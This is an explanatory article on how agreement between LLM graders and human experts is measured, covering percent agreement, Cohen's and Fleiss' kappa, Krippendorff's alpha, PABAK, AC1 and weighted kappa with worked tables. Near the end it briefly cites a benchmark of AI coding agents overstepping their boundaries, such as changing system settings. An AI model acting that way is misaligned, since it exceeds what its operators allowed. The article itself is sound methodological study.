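# Measuring agreement between AI graders and human experts, and deciding when the grader can replace annotators

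## What does it mean for an AI grader to agree with experts?

An AI grader is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that rates or labels items by following written instructions. An item is anything that receives one rating, such as a student essay, a chatbot's reply to a medical question, or such a reply paired with a single criterion ("mentions the side effects"). Researchers mostly use the terms "LLM judge" and "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Anyone who labels items is an annotator, and an annotator with training in the field is an expert. AI graders have since spread quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used them in healthcare alone, of which 7 appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

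The case for replacing human annotators with an AI grader usually rests on the grader's agreement with experts, often reported as a single percentage. "Agreement with experts" can refer to several different quantities, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

Graders do three main kinds of work. They score an item against a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each score; they assign a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe"; or they choose the better of two answers. Results from one kind of work do not carry over to the others. For example, a grader may reliably pick the better of two essays and still score both a point too high. The field's best-known figure, agreement of over 80% between the model GPT-4 and human preferences, dates from 2023 and comes from choices between two chatbot answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) contrasts that setting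 with awarding points under a rubric, as an examiner does.

A program can grade some tasks without any judgement, for example by running tests on code or comparing a company's reported revenue with the true figure. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends exact matching for questions like the one about revenue, but notes that many tasks have several correct answers and that experts may disagree on whether a research summary is comprehensive. In medicine, Li and colleagues point out, the older automatic measures count overlapping words, which is a poor indication of whether a discharge summary is correct. When there is no answer key, researchers turn to experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to use the collective ratings of several annotators in place of the unavailable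 true, or "gold", labels.

Expert ratings are also slow to collect, and they cost money. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended legal tasks, three experts each scored 50 instances at roughly $1.50 per instance, about $221 in all. At the same rate, a hundred thousand instances would cost around $450,000, and anyone who tests new models every few weeks would have to pay that each time.

### Scales, and the table of two raters' labels

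A rater is a human or AI that assigns ratings. Raters use two kinds of scale, nominal and ordinal. Nominal categories have no order, as when raters label a customer's message a complaint, a question or a thank-you note. Ordinal categories have an order, as in scores from 1 to 5, so two raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree less than two who give a 1 and a 5. Many studies use more than one scale. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three senior law students and three AI graders read AI-written analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of four steps of legal reasoning, the raters marked whether the step occurred (yes or no) and how comprehensive it was (1 to 5).

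The basic tool for comparing two raters is a table that crosses their labels. Suppose an expert and an AI grader each mark the same 100 answers "pass" or "fail":

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: pass** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Expert: fail** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells count the answers to which both raters gave the same label, 80 + 6 = 86 in total. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters match, here 86%. The other two cells count the disagreements. The grader was harsher than the expert on ten answers and more lenient on four.

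A program that marks every answer "pass" without reading it would match the expert on all 90 passing answers and miss all ten failing ones, so its agreement would be 90%. It would score higher than this grader, which caught six of the ten failing answers. In general, if a rater always gives the same label, its agreement equals the share of reference answers with that label.

Real data are often this lopsided. Calderon and colleagues cite SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The majority rating for consistency was 5 out of 5 on 89% of the items, so a rater that always answers "5" matches the majority rating 89% of the time. In the cases that Raina and colleagues used, the Court found a violation 77% of the time. Under two of three prompts, GPT-5.4 forecast the Court's rulings with exactly 77% accuracy, the same as always predicting a violation. *Balanced Accuracy*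 (2025) warns that such imbalance is common in safety evaluation.

A more extreme table comes from Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two raters agree on 90 items out of 100, all of them "yes". Each rater also answers "no" five times, and never about the same item. Their agreement is 90%, yet they have no shared idea of what a "no" looks like. (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce, falls slightly below zero for this table.)

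The percentage also depends on which items are counted. When the task is a choice between two answers, researchers often drop the items that the human raters called a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this when they tested 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity*, so their agreement figure covers only the pairs in which people saw a difference.

### Agreement with whom?

When several experts rate the same items, there are at least three kinds of agreement to measure: among the experts, between the grader and each expert, and between the grader and a consensus label. A consensus label merges the experts' ratings into one label per item, often by majority vote.

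In a hypothetical example, three experts mark ten answers "pass" or "fail". They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four. One AI grader matches the experts on the six unanimous answers and sides with the majority on the rest. Another also matches them on the six but sides with the lone dissenter on the rest. Both graders agree with at least one expert on every answer, but the second agrees with the majority on only six of the ten.

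| Percent agreement | Grader sides with the majority | Grader sides with the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Between two experts, average of all pairs | 73% | 73% |
| Between grader and single expert, average of three | 87% | 73% |
| Between grader and majority label | 100% | 60% |
| Between grader and at least one expert | 100% | 100% |

The dissenting grader agrees with individual experts exactly as often as they agree with one another, so a researcher could truthfully report that it "matches human agreement" even though it gets four out of ten majority labels wrong. The last row is the most lenient standard. On a pass/fail scale, either label meets it whenever the experts split, because at least one expert chose each label.

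Li and colleagues cite a similar real case, a grader of medical summaries from Chen, Wen and Zulkernine's *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (2025). The grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

Papers differ in which of these quantities they report. The 79% agreement in *LexRubric* is an average over three comparisons with single experts. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three annotators agreed pairwise on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses, and the researchers then compared each AI grader with the human consensus. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that, on one score, the grader reached a kappa of 0.77 against labels merged from five experts, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.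 The paper concludes that the two are comparable. That conclusion is premature, because a label merged from five people is usually less noisy than any one person's label, which gave the grader an easier target. A fair comparison would measure the grader and an expert against the same reference. Calderon and colleagues object on similar grounds to using agreement coefficients for this purpose, because the coefficients describe how well a group agrees internally, not how the grader compares with the group.

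### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable when different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same score, and valid when they measure what they are supposed to measure. Two examiners who both reward neat handwriting on a history exam will agree closely, but their grades will be a poor measure of how well the students know history.

An AI grader can be very consistent with itself and still be biased. For example, a grader that always chose the answer on the left would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues ran graders several times on the same pairs of answers and also showed each pair in both orders. Two of the graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect repetition, but both also tended to favour answers in a particular position. Over the two orders combined, a grader that looks only at content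 should pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time, which is 19 percentage points too often.

Agreement among different AI graders is not much better evidence that they agree with experts. In the human-rights study, the three AI graders agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than the law students did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters). Yet each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders share a scoring pattern of their own. The evidence for this is limited because the sample had only 22 cases and the students' scores varied little, which partly explains the low correlations. Their scores clustered at the top of the scale and were within one point of each other 87% of the time.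 Still, the graders' agreement with one another did not show that they would agree with the students.

Agreement with experts can be evidence of validity or of reliability, depending on how far one trusts the expert ratings. By the usual convention, which Shankar and Bangdiwala record, agreement with a gold standard counts as validity and agreement with another rater as reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that much of the literature trusts expert ratings too readily. Early studies validated graders mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings often rested on loosely defined criteria and may not have been valid themselves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both people and AI graders shift their preference towards answers with fake references or rich formatting,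 whether or not the answers are correct. Agreement on those answers would be high, but it would not show that the grader can judge correctness. An expert who looked up the references would no longer agree with the grader, so it helps to know what instructions the experts had and how much time they spent.

### Three meanings of "replace"

How much agreement is enough depends on the job the grader will take over, and people use "replace" for three different jobs.

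The most modest role for an AI grader is to stand in for one annotator on a panel. The grader has to be about as good as an ordinary member, and the other members can outvote its mistakes. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests for this. A grader passes if its average kappa with the human annotators is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. The graders that passed had values from 0.781 to 0.816, which supports using them as individual panel members.

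Matching a single expert is not enough to justify replacing a panel. Suppose each of three experts labels 80% of pass/fail items correctly and their errors are independent. The majority label is then correct on about 90% of items (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A grader that is also correct 80% of the time could serve as a fourth annotator, but replacing all three experts with it would double the error rate, from about 10% to 20%. To replace the panel, a grader has to be as accurate as the panel's combined label. With only the grader's label, the researcher would also lose the two-to-one splits that flag doubtful items.

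The remaining job is to estimate a system's average score, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that experts would pass. Individual ratings don't matter here, and errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table of 100 answers above, the expert passed 90 and the grader 84. The six-point gap is the difference between the two disagreement cells, 10 − 4, divided by the number of items; Shankar and Bangdiwala list this as the bias index. A grader can therefore be better for this job even if it agrees with the expert less often. On 100 answers, a grader that is too harsh on ten and too lenient on ten others agrees with the expert only 80% of the time but gets the pass rate exactly right, while a grader whose only errors are being too harsh on ten answers agrees 90% of the time but puts the pass rate ten points too low.

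Averaging ratings can substantially increase the agreement between AI graders and humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and AI ratings of how language models behave. On 300 single samples of behaviour, the correlation between human and AI ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78. The researchers chose the samples to give a wide spread of scores, which probably inflates these correlations.

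Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however. On the conciseness of the legal analyses, Raina and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.54 points below the students on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.44 points above them, so the choice of grader could change a system's average by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The graders and the students still ranked the three prompts in the same order. A consistent bias makes absolute scores inaccurate, but it does not change the ranking if it is the same for every system. Researchers who need accurate absolute scores have to estimate the bias, which requires some expert ratings of the same items. Calderon and colleagues separate the statistical methods for correcting average scores from the question of replacing annotators, because a grader that is unfit to replace anyone can still yield a usable average after correction.

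## How do kappa and alpha correct for agreement by chance?

If an expert passes 90 out of 100 answers, a program that passes every answer will agree with the expert on 90 of them without reading any. Researchers therefore compare the raters' agreement with a baseline, the agreement that their label frequencies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all make this comparison and differ mainly in how they calculate the baseline.

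### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. Suppose an expert and an AI grader each decide whether 100 medical answers mention a drug's side effects:

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: yes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Expert: no** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The expert and the grader match on 40 + 30 = 70 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. The baseline is the expected agreement, p_e, which is how often they would match if both kept their label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the answers. The expert says "yes" 50% of the time and the grader 60%, so both would say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the answers and "no" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This makes p_e 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

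Kappa is the agreement above the baseline, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved above it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than blind labelling would give, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Kappa also equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement, here 1 − 0.30/0.50, and this form is often easier to reason with.

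The program that passes everything has 90% agreement, and its expected agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. The grader has only 86% agreement, but its expected agreement is 77.2%, so its kappa is 0.39. Kappa correctly ranks the grader above the program, reversing the order given by percent agreement.

The baseline also adjusts for the number of labels. Two raters who pick labels at random match half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Agreement percentages are therefore not comparable between scales with different numbers of labels.

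### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels of both raters instead of each rater's own label frequencies. In the table above, 110 of the 200 labels are "yes", or 55%. The expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and pi is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than kappa, and that the two are equal when both raters have the same label frequencies.

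The gap between kappa and pi is usually small, but it matters when a grader is consistently too lenient or too harsh. With the 40 shared "yes" labels and 30 shared "no" labels, if the 30 disagreements are split evenly, 15 in each direction, kappa and pi are both 0.39. If the grader instead said "yes" and the expert "no" in all 30 disagreements, percent agreement is still 70% and pi is still 0.39, but kappa rises to 0.44. Kappa is higher because the grader now says "yes" 70% of the time and the expert 40%, so they would match less often by chance.

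So a one-sided grader can get a higher kappa than an even-handed one with the same number of errors. Shankar and Bangdiwala give a more extreme example with two tables, both showing 60% agreement. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" 60% of the time and the other 70%, but 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%. Part of that difference is because the labels in the second table are also more balanced overall. Anyone who reports kappa for an AI grader should report both raters' label frequencies alongside it.

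Fleiss extended the method to more than two raters in 1971. His coefficient is called Fleiss' kappa, but Artstein and Poesio class it as a generalisation of Scott's pi because it pools the labels of all raters. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters whose labels match. The three experts in the earlier example were unanimous on six answers and split two to one on four, so their observed agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.733. If 18 of the 30 labels are "pass", expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.733 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.44.

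### Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa in its original form needs the same number of ratings for every item, but real data often have gaps, sometimes because of the rating instructions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of scientific papers. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had judged it correct. Under such a rule, when two raters disagree about correctness, only one of them rates significance.

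Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps because it works with whatever pairs of ratings exist. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose three experts mark four answers and one rating is missing:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | pass | pass | pass |
| **Answer B** | pass | pass | fail |
| **Answer C** | fail | fail | fail |
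| **Answer D** | pass | pass | (missing) |

The observed disagreement is the average share of mismatched pairs per answer, weighted by each answer's number of ratings. Only answer B has any mismatches, in two of its three pairs. It has three of the 11 ratings, so the observed disagreement is (3 × 2/3) / 11 = 0.182.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random without replacement from all 11, seven "pass" and four "fail", will differ. This is 2 × 7 × 4 / (11 × 10) = 0.509. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.182/0.509 = 0.64.

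Answer D is missing a rating, but it still contributes its one matching pair to alpha. With the original Fleiss' kappa, the researcher would have to drop answer D, and the other three answers give a value of 0.55. An item with only one rating has no pair, so it contributes nothing to alpha.

When no ratings are missing and the categories have no order, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi or Fleiss' kappa. It includes a small correction for sample size because the second rating is drawn without replacing the first. For the table of 100 medical answers, alpha is 0.397 and pi is 0.394. Alpha can also use different distances between labels, which makes it suitable for ordered scores. Artstein and Poesio explain that with squared distances, alpha compares the variance of the ratings of a single item with the variance of all the ratings.

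### Which coefficient fits which design

The choice depends on how many ratings each item has and on whether the raters are interchangeable.

| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| The same two raters label every item, in unordered categories | Cohen's kappa, or Scott's pi if differences in leniency should not raise the score |
| Three or more ratings per item, the same number for each | Fleiss' kappa |
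| Missing ratings, or a varying number per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa for two raters, alpha with a suitable distance for more |

A rater may give one item several labels, such as "inaccurate" and "rude" for the same reply. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa can't be used on such data because they require exactly one label per item. Alpha can be used if the researcher defines a distance between sets of labels, but Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different values of alpha for the same ratings. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) extends Fleiss' kappa to items with several labels. This version also covers labels that become available only after another choice, like the significance ratings that depend on a verdict of "correct".

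Fleiss' kappa and alpha treat all raters as interchangeable, which suits a panel of experts but not a comparison between the panel and an AI grader. With three experts and one grader, three of the six pairs of raters don't include the grader. A single coefficient for all four raters could therefore be high because the experts agree with one another. Calculating one coefficient for the experts and a separate one for the grader paired with each expert is more informative.

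*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) shows how one study may need several coefficients. The researchers gave annotators some questions twice to check whether each annotator was consistent. The two answers were identical 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Between annotators, Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 and the average pairwise weighted kappa was 0.59.

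### Why kappa can be low when raters nearly always agree

Suppose an expert and a grader mark 100 answers, and almost all of the answers are good:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: pass** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Expert: fail** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Suppose an AI grader and a human expert each pass 94 of 100 items and disagree on eight, so their agreement is 92%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If the labels were balanced, with 46 shared passes, 46 shared fails and the same eight disagreements, expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84.

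The disagreement form of kappa compares the eight observed disagreements with the number that blind labelling at these frequencies would produce, which is about 11 in the first case and 50 in the second. Eight is most of 11 but a small part of 50, so kappa is much lower in the first case. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, because kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the raters disagree.

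*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two veterinary ophthalmologists examined dogs' eyes for an abnormality and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. On 60 left eyes, they agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and disagreed seven times. Agreement was 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that shared "yes" and "no" verdicts were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

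Kappa can still be high when labels are skewed. The same two examiners agreed on "yes" for 51 right eyes and on "no" for six, and disagreed on one. Kappa was 0.91, although close to 90% of the verdicts were again "yes". *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) has a more skewed example, in which two annotators looked for claims among the 667 sentences of a paper. One marked five sentences and the other six, with four in common. Agreement was 99.6% and kappa was 0.72. When a label is rare, kappa depends heavily on whether the raters apply it to the same items.

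Kappa also depends on whether the raters use a label equally often. In the left-eye data, one examiner said "no" twice and the other seven times. Even if both of the first examiner's "no" verdicts had been among the other's seven, kappa would have reached only 0.41. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting this maximum along with kappa. A large gap between the two means that the raters could have agreed better on individual items without changing how often they used each label.

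Statisticians disagree about whether the paradox is a flaw. Gwet, who proposed an alternative called AC1, objects to how Cohen calculates the baseline. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, argues that multiplying the raters' frequencies gives a meaningful probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent, which they aren't when the raters mostly agree. In a reply that Moons and Vandervieren quote, Kraemer and colleagues say that reliable measurement is always hard in a very homogeneous population. If nearly every answer is good, raters have little variation to detect.

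Gwet is right that Cohen's baseline does not estimate how many labels the raters guessed. But it is useful even if nobody guessed, because it is the agreement expected from a rater that picks labels at random, using only their frequencies. Anyone deciding whether to use an AI grader needs to know whether it does better than that.

Label frequencies can also make kappa misleadingly high. Suppose two raters apply two criteria, each to the same number of answers. Both raters say "yes" to 90% of answers on one criterion and 10% on the other, each picking those answers at random. They agree 82% of the time on each criterion, with a kappa of 0. If a researcher pools the two criteria, "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, so the expected agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. That 0.64 comes entirely from the raters knowing which criterion usually gets a "yes". *Designing a Robust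 LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* notes this effect in its own results, where the pooled coefficients were higher than the average over the separate dimensions. Rubric-based grading is prone to the same problem because its items are often pairs of an answer and a criterion.

### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who distrust a low kappa usually replace it with one of two statistics. The first, prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets the expected agreement for two labels at 50%, regardless of how often each label occurs. The formula then reduces to 2 × p_o − 1. For the table with 92% agreement, this gives 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84, which is also the kappa of the balanced version of the table.

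AgreeStat lists six authors or teams who independently arrived at this coefficient between 1945 and 1981, before it had its current name. In its general form, the baseline is 1 divided by the number of labels. Scott objected in 1955 that unused labels would then raise the result. With 70% agreement, the coefficient is 0.40 for two labels and 0.55 if the scale has a third, unused label. Gwet replies that adding dummy labels is malpractice, not a statistical problem. But labels can go unused without any bad intent, for example when raters give only 4s and 5s on a five-point scale.

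Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different baseline. For two labels, the expected agreement is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the pooled share of one label. In the table, π is 0.94, so expected agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. This baseline equals 1 minus Scott's. Both are 0.50 when the labels are balanced, but as one label becomes more common, AC1's baseline falls towards 0 and Scott's rises towards 1. The choice therefore hardly matters on balanced data. In AgreeStat's example, with 75% agreement, kappa is 0.51 and pi, AC1 and the equivalent of PABAK are all 0.50.

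The usual objection to PABAK and AC1 is that they describe an idealised situation. Kowalska and colleagues make this point about PABAK, which ignores real differences in prevalence. The PABAK of 0.84 is the kappa the raters would get on a set with as many fails as passes if they still disagreed only eight times, and nobody has shown that they would. They might disagree much more often, since they agreed on only two fails in the actual data. AC1 doesn't assume balanced labels, but its low baseline for chance agreement gives a similar result.

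A comparison with the program that passes everything makes the problem concrete. The expert is the one from the table above, who passed 94 answers and failed six:

| | Grader | Program that always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 |

Like percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 rank the program above the grader, which is the wrong order if the goal is to find bad answers.

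Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, nevertheless suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. In their example, three evaluators noted whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that kappa was misleading.

Zec and colleagues' counts suggest that kappa describes the "community" ratings better than AC1 does. One evaluator chose "community" four times, another chose it six times, and the third never did. Those ten labels were spread over nine trials, so only one trial got the label from two evaluators. A reader could not have relied on these ratings to find the community trials. Kappa is also the better description of the evaluators' ratings of trial design, where kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues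 say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to percent agreement when one label dominates. For their table in which the raters never agreed on a "no", B is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.89, so both add almost nothing to the percent agreement of 90%.

### Agreement on each label, and macro-F1

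A better response to skewed labels is to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the table with 92% agreement, this gives 2 × 90 / (94 + 94) = 0.96 for "pass" and 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33 for "fail", which shows the grader's poor agreement on "fail" that the overall figure hides. For the dogs' left eyes, Kowalska and colleagues report 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

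Machine learning researchers call this quantity the F1 score of a label. For "fail", it combines precision (the share of the grader's fails that the expert also failed) with recall (the share of the expert's fails that the grader caught). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Medical benchmarks use it to compare AI graders with physicians when most labels are the same. In the example, macro-F1 is (0.96 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.65. The program that passes everything gets 0.97 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", an average of 0.48.

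Macro-F1 is higher than kappa largely because the two use different scales. For two labels, 2 × macro-F1 − 1 is exactly Scott's pi. When both raters use each label the same number of times, as here, it is also Cohen's kappa, so a macro-F1 of 0.645 is equivalent to a kappa of 2 × 0.645 − 1 = 0.29. A macro-F1 of 0.5 corresponds to a pi of 0, and macro-F1 depends on label frequencies just as pi does. The separate F1 scores are more useful than their average because they show which label has lower agreement.

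### A kappa of 0.067 with 93% agreement

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their work. It labelled each step by its role, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and marked how the steps were connected. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 25 traces and judged whether the annotations were correct.

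The experts found almost all of them correct. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of their verdicts, but the average kappa was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed the low kappa to how common the "correct" verdict was, and also reported PABAK (0.853) as the more informative measure. With two possible verdicts, however, PABAK is just percent agreement rescaled, so it adds no information to the 92.6%.

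Two of the experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 verdicts about steps, disagreeing on only five, but their kappa was −0.006. With so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if the two never marked the same annotation as wrong. Kappa was slightly negative in four of the six comparisons, and the highest value was 0.233.

This suggests that the experts rarely objected to the same annotations, so their verdicts are weak evidence about which annotations are wrong or what an error looks like. It doesn't show that the experts were careless or that the annotations were bad. There may have been very few clear errors to find, and the objections may have been about borderline cases. The kappa of 0.067 is also not meaningfully comparable to the kappa of a study in which half the labels were wrong.

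The study also reports that the experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, more often than with one another, and concludes that the model's annotations are comparable in quality to the experts' own. This comparison is weak because the experts were reviewing existing annotations, so agreeing with the model meant accepting its label. Judging from the percentages, one expert rejected 39 annotations of steps and another rejected four different ones, so they disagreed with each other 43 times, more often than either disagreed with the model. Reviewers who each reject a few annotations, and different ones, will always agree with the model more than with each other. A stronger test would have the experts annotate some traces from scratch, or add known errors to the sample to see whether the experts catch them.

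Rare labels may be only part of the reason for a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI coding agents overstep their boundaries, compared several AI graders with human annotators and found kappas close to zero or negative on some measures. The researchers attribute this largely to the prevalence paradox, because in some kinds of task the agents hardly ever changed system settings or ran into time limits. But they also read the graders' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that the graders failed to keep an accurate count of the resources the agent had used. If so, the graders have a real weakness that switching to PABAK or AC1 would have made harder to notice.

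## How does weighted kappa treat near misses on a rating scale?

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. This makes sense for unordered labels, but it is too strict for scores, because even the same rater will often give a score one point different on a second reading. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) mentions an assessor who accidentally scored the same essay twice, four days apart, on nine criteria with ten-point scales. Five scores were identical and the other four differed by one point.

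### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalised the coefficient so that researchers can decide how serious each kind of disagreement is:

κ_w = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

Each pair of labels has a weight, which is 0 if the labels match. The observed disagreement is the average weight over all items, and the expected disagreement is the average weight under the same blind labelling as for plain kappa. If every mismatch has a weight of 1, the result is plain kappa.

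Researchers mostly use linear weights, which are proportional to the distance between the two scores, or quadratic weights, which are proportional to the square of that distance. On a four-point scale, the linear weights for scores zero, one, two and three levels apart are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the quadratic weights are 0, 1/9, 4/9 and 1. A three-level miss therefore counts three times as much as a one-level miss under linear weights and nine times as much under quadratic weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change weighted kappa, so the whole-number distances or their squares give the same result as these fractions.

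Suppose experts score 100 answers from 1 to 4 and use each level 25 times. Two AI graders each match the experts on 80 answers:

- The near-miss grader is one level off on the other 20. It swaps levels 1 and 2 on ten answers, five in each direction, and levels 3 and 4 on another ten.
- The far-miss grader is three levels off on its 20. It gives ten of the worst answers a 4 and ten of the best a 1.

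Both graders still use each level 25 times. If two raters picked among the four levels at random, using each equally often, the average squared distance between their scores would be 2.5. The near-miss grader's average squared distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so its quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2/2.5 = 0.92. The far-miss grader's average is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so its kappa is 1 − 1.8/2.5 = 0.28.

| | Near-miss grader | Far-miss grader |
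|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Both weighted versions of kappa distinguish a grader that is slightly off from one that gives top marks to some of the worst answers, while exact agreement and plain kappa do not.

### Linear or quadratic weights

Quadratic weights are more common than linear weights, and they usually give a higher kappa because most disagreements between competent raters are small. A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights is therefore hard to interpret. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

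*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) credits Vanbelle and Albert with a simple interpretation of linear weighted kappa. A four-point scale can be cut into "low" and "high" in three places, and each cut gives an ordinary two-label kappa. Linear weighted kappa is the average of these three kappas, weighted by the expected disagreement at each cut. For the near-miss grader, the kappas are 0.73 for the cut between 1 and 2, 1.00 between 2 and 3, and 0.73 between 3 and 4, so if 3 is the pass mark, this grader makes no mistakes about who passes. For the far-miss grader, the kappas are 0.47, 0.60 and 0.47.

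Warrens recommends linear weights because quadratic kappa can ignore exact agreement in the middle of the scale. He gives three tables for a three-level scale that differ only in how often both raters chose the middle level:

| Shared middle ratings | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 29 items | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 of 50 items | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
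| 71 of 100 items | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The result is exact if the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses it symmetrically, such as giving as many 1s as 3s on a three-point scale. Each additional item that both raters give the middle rating then reduces the observed and expected squared disagreement in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

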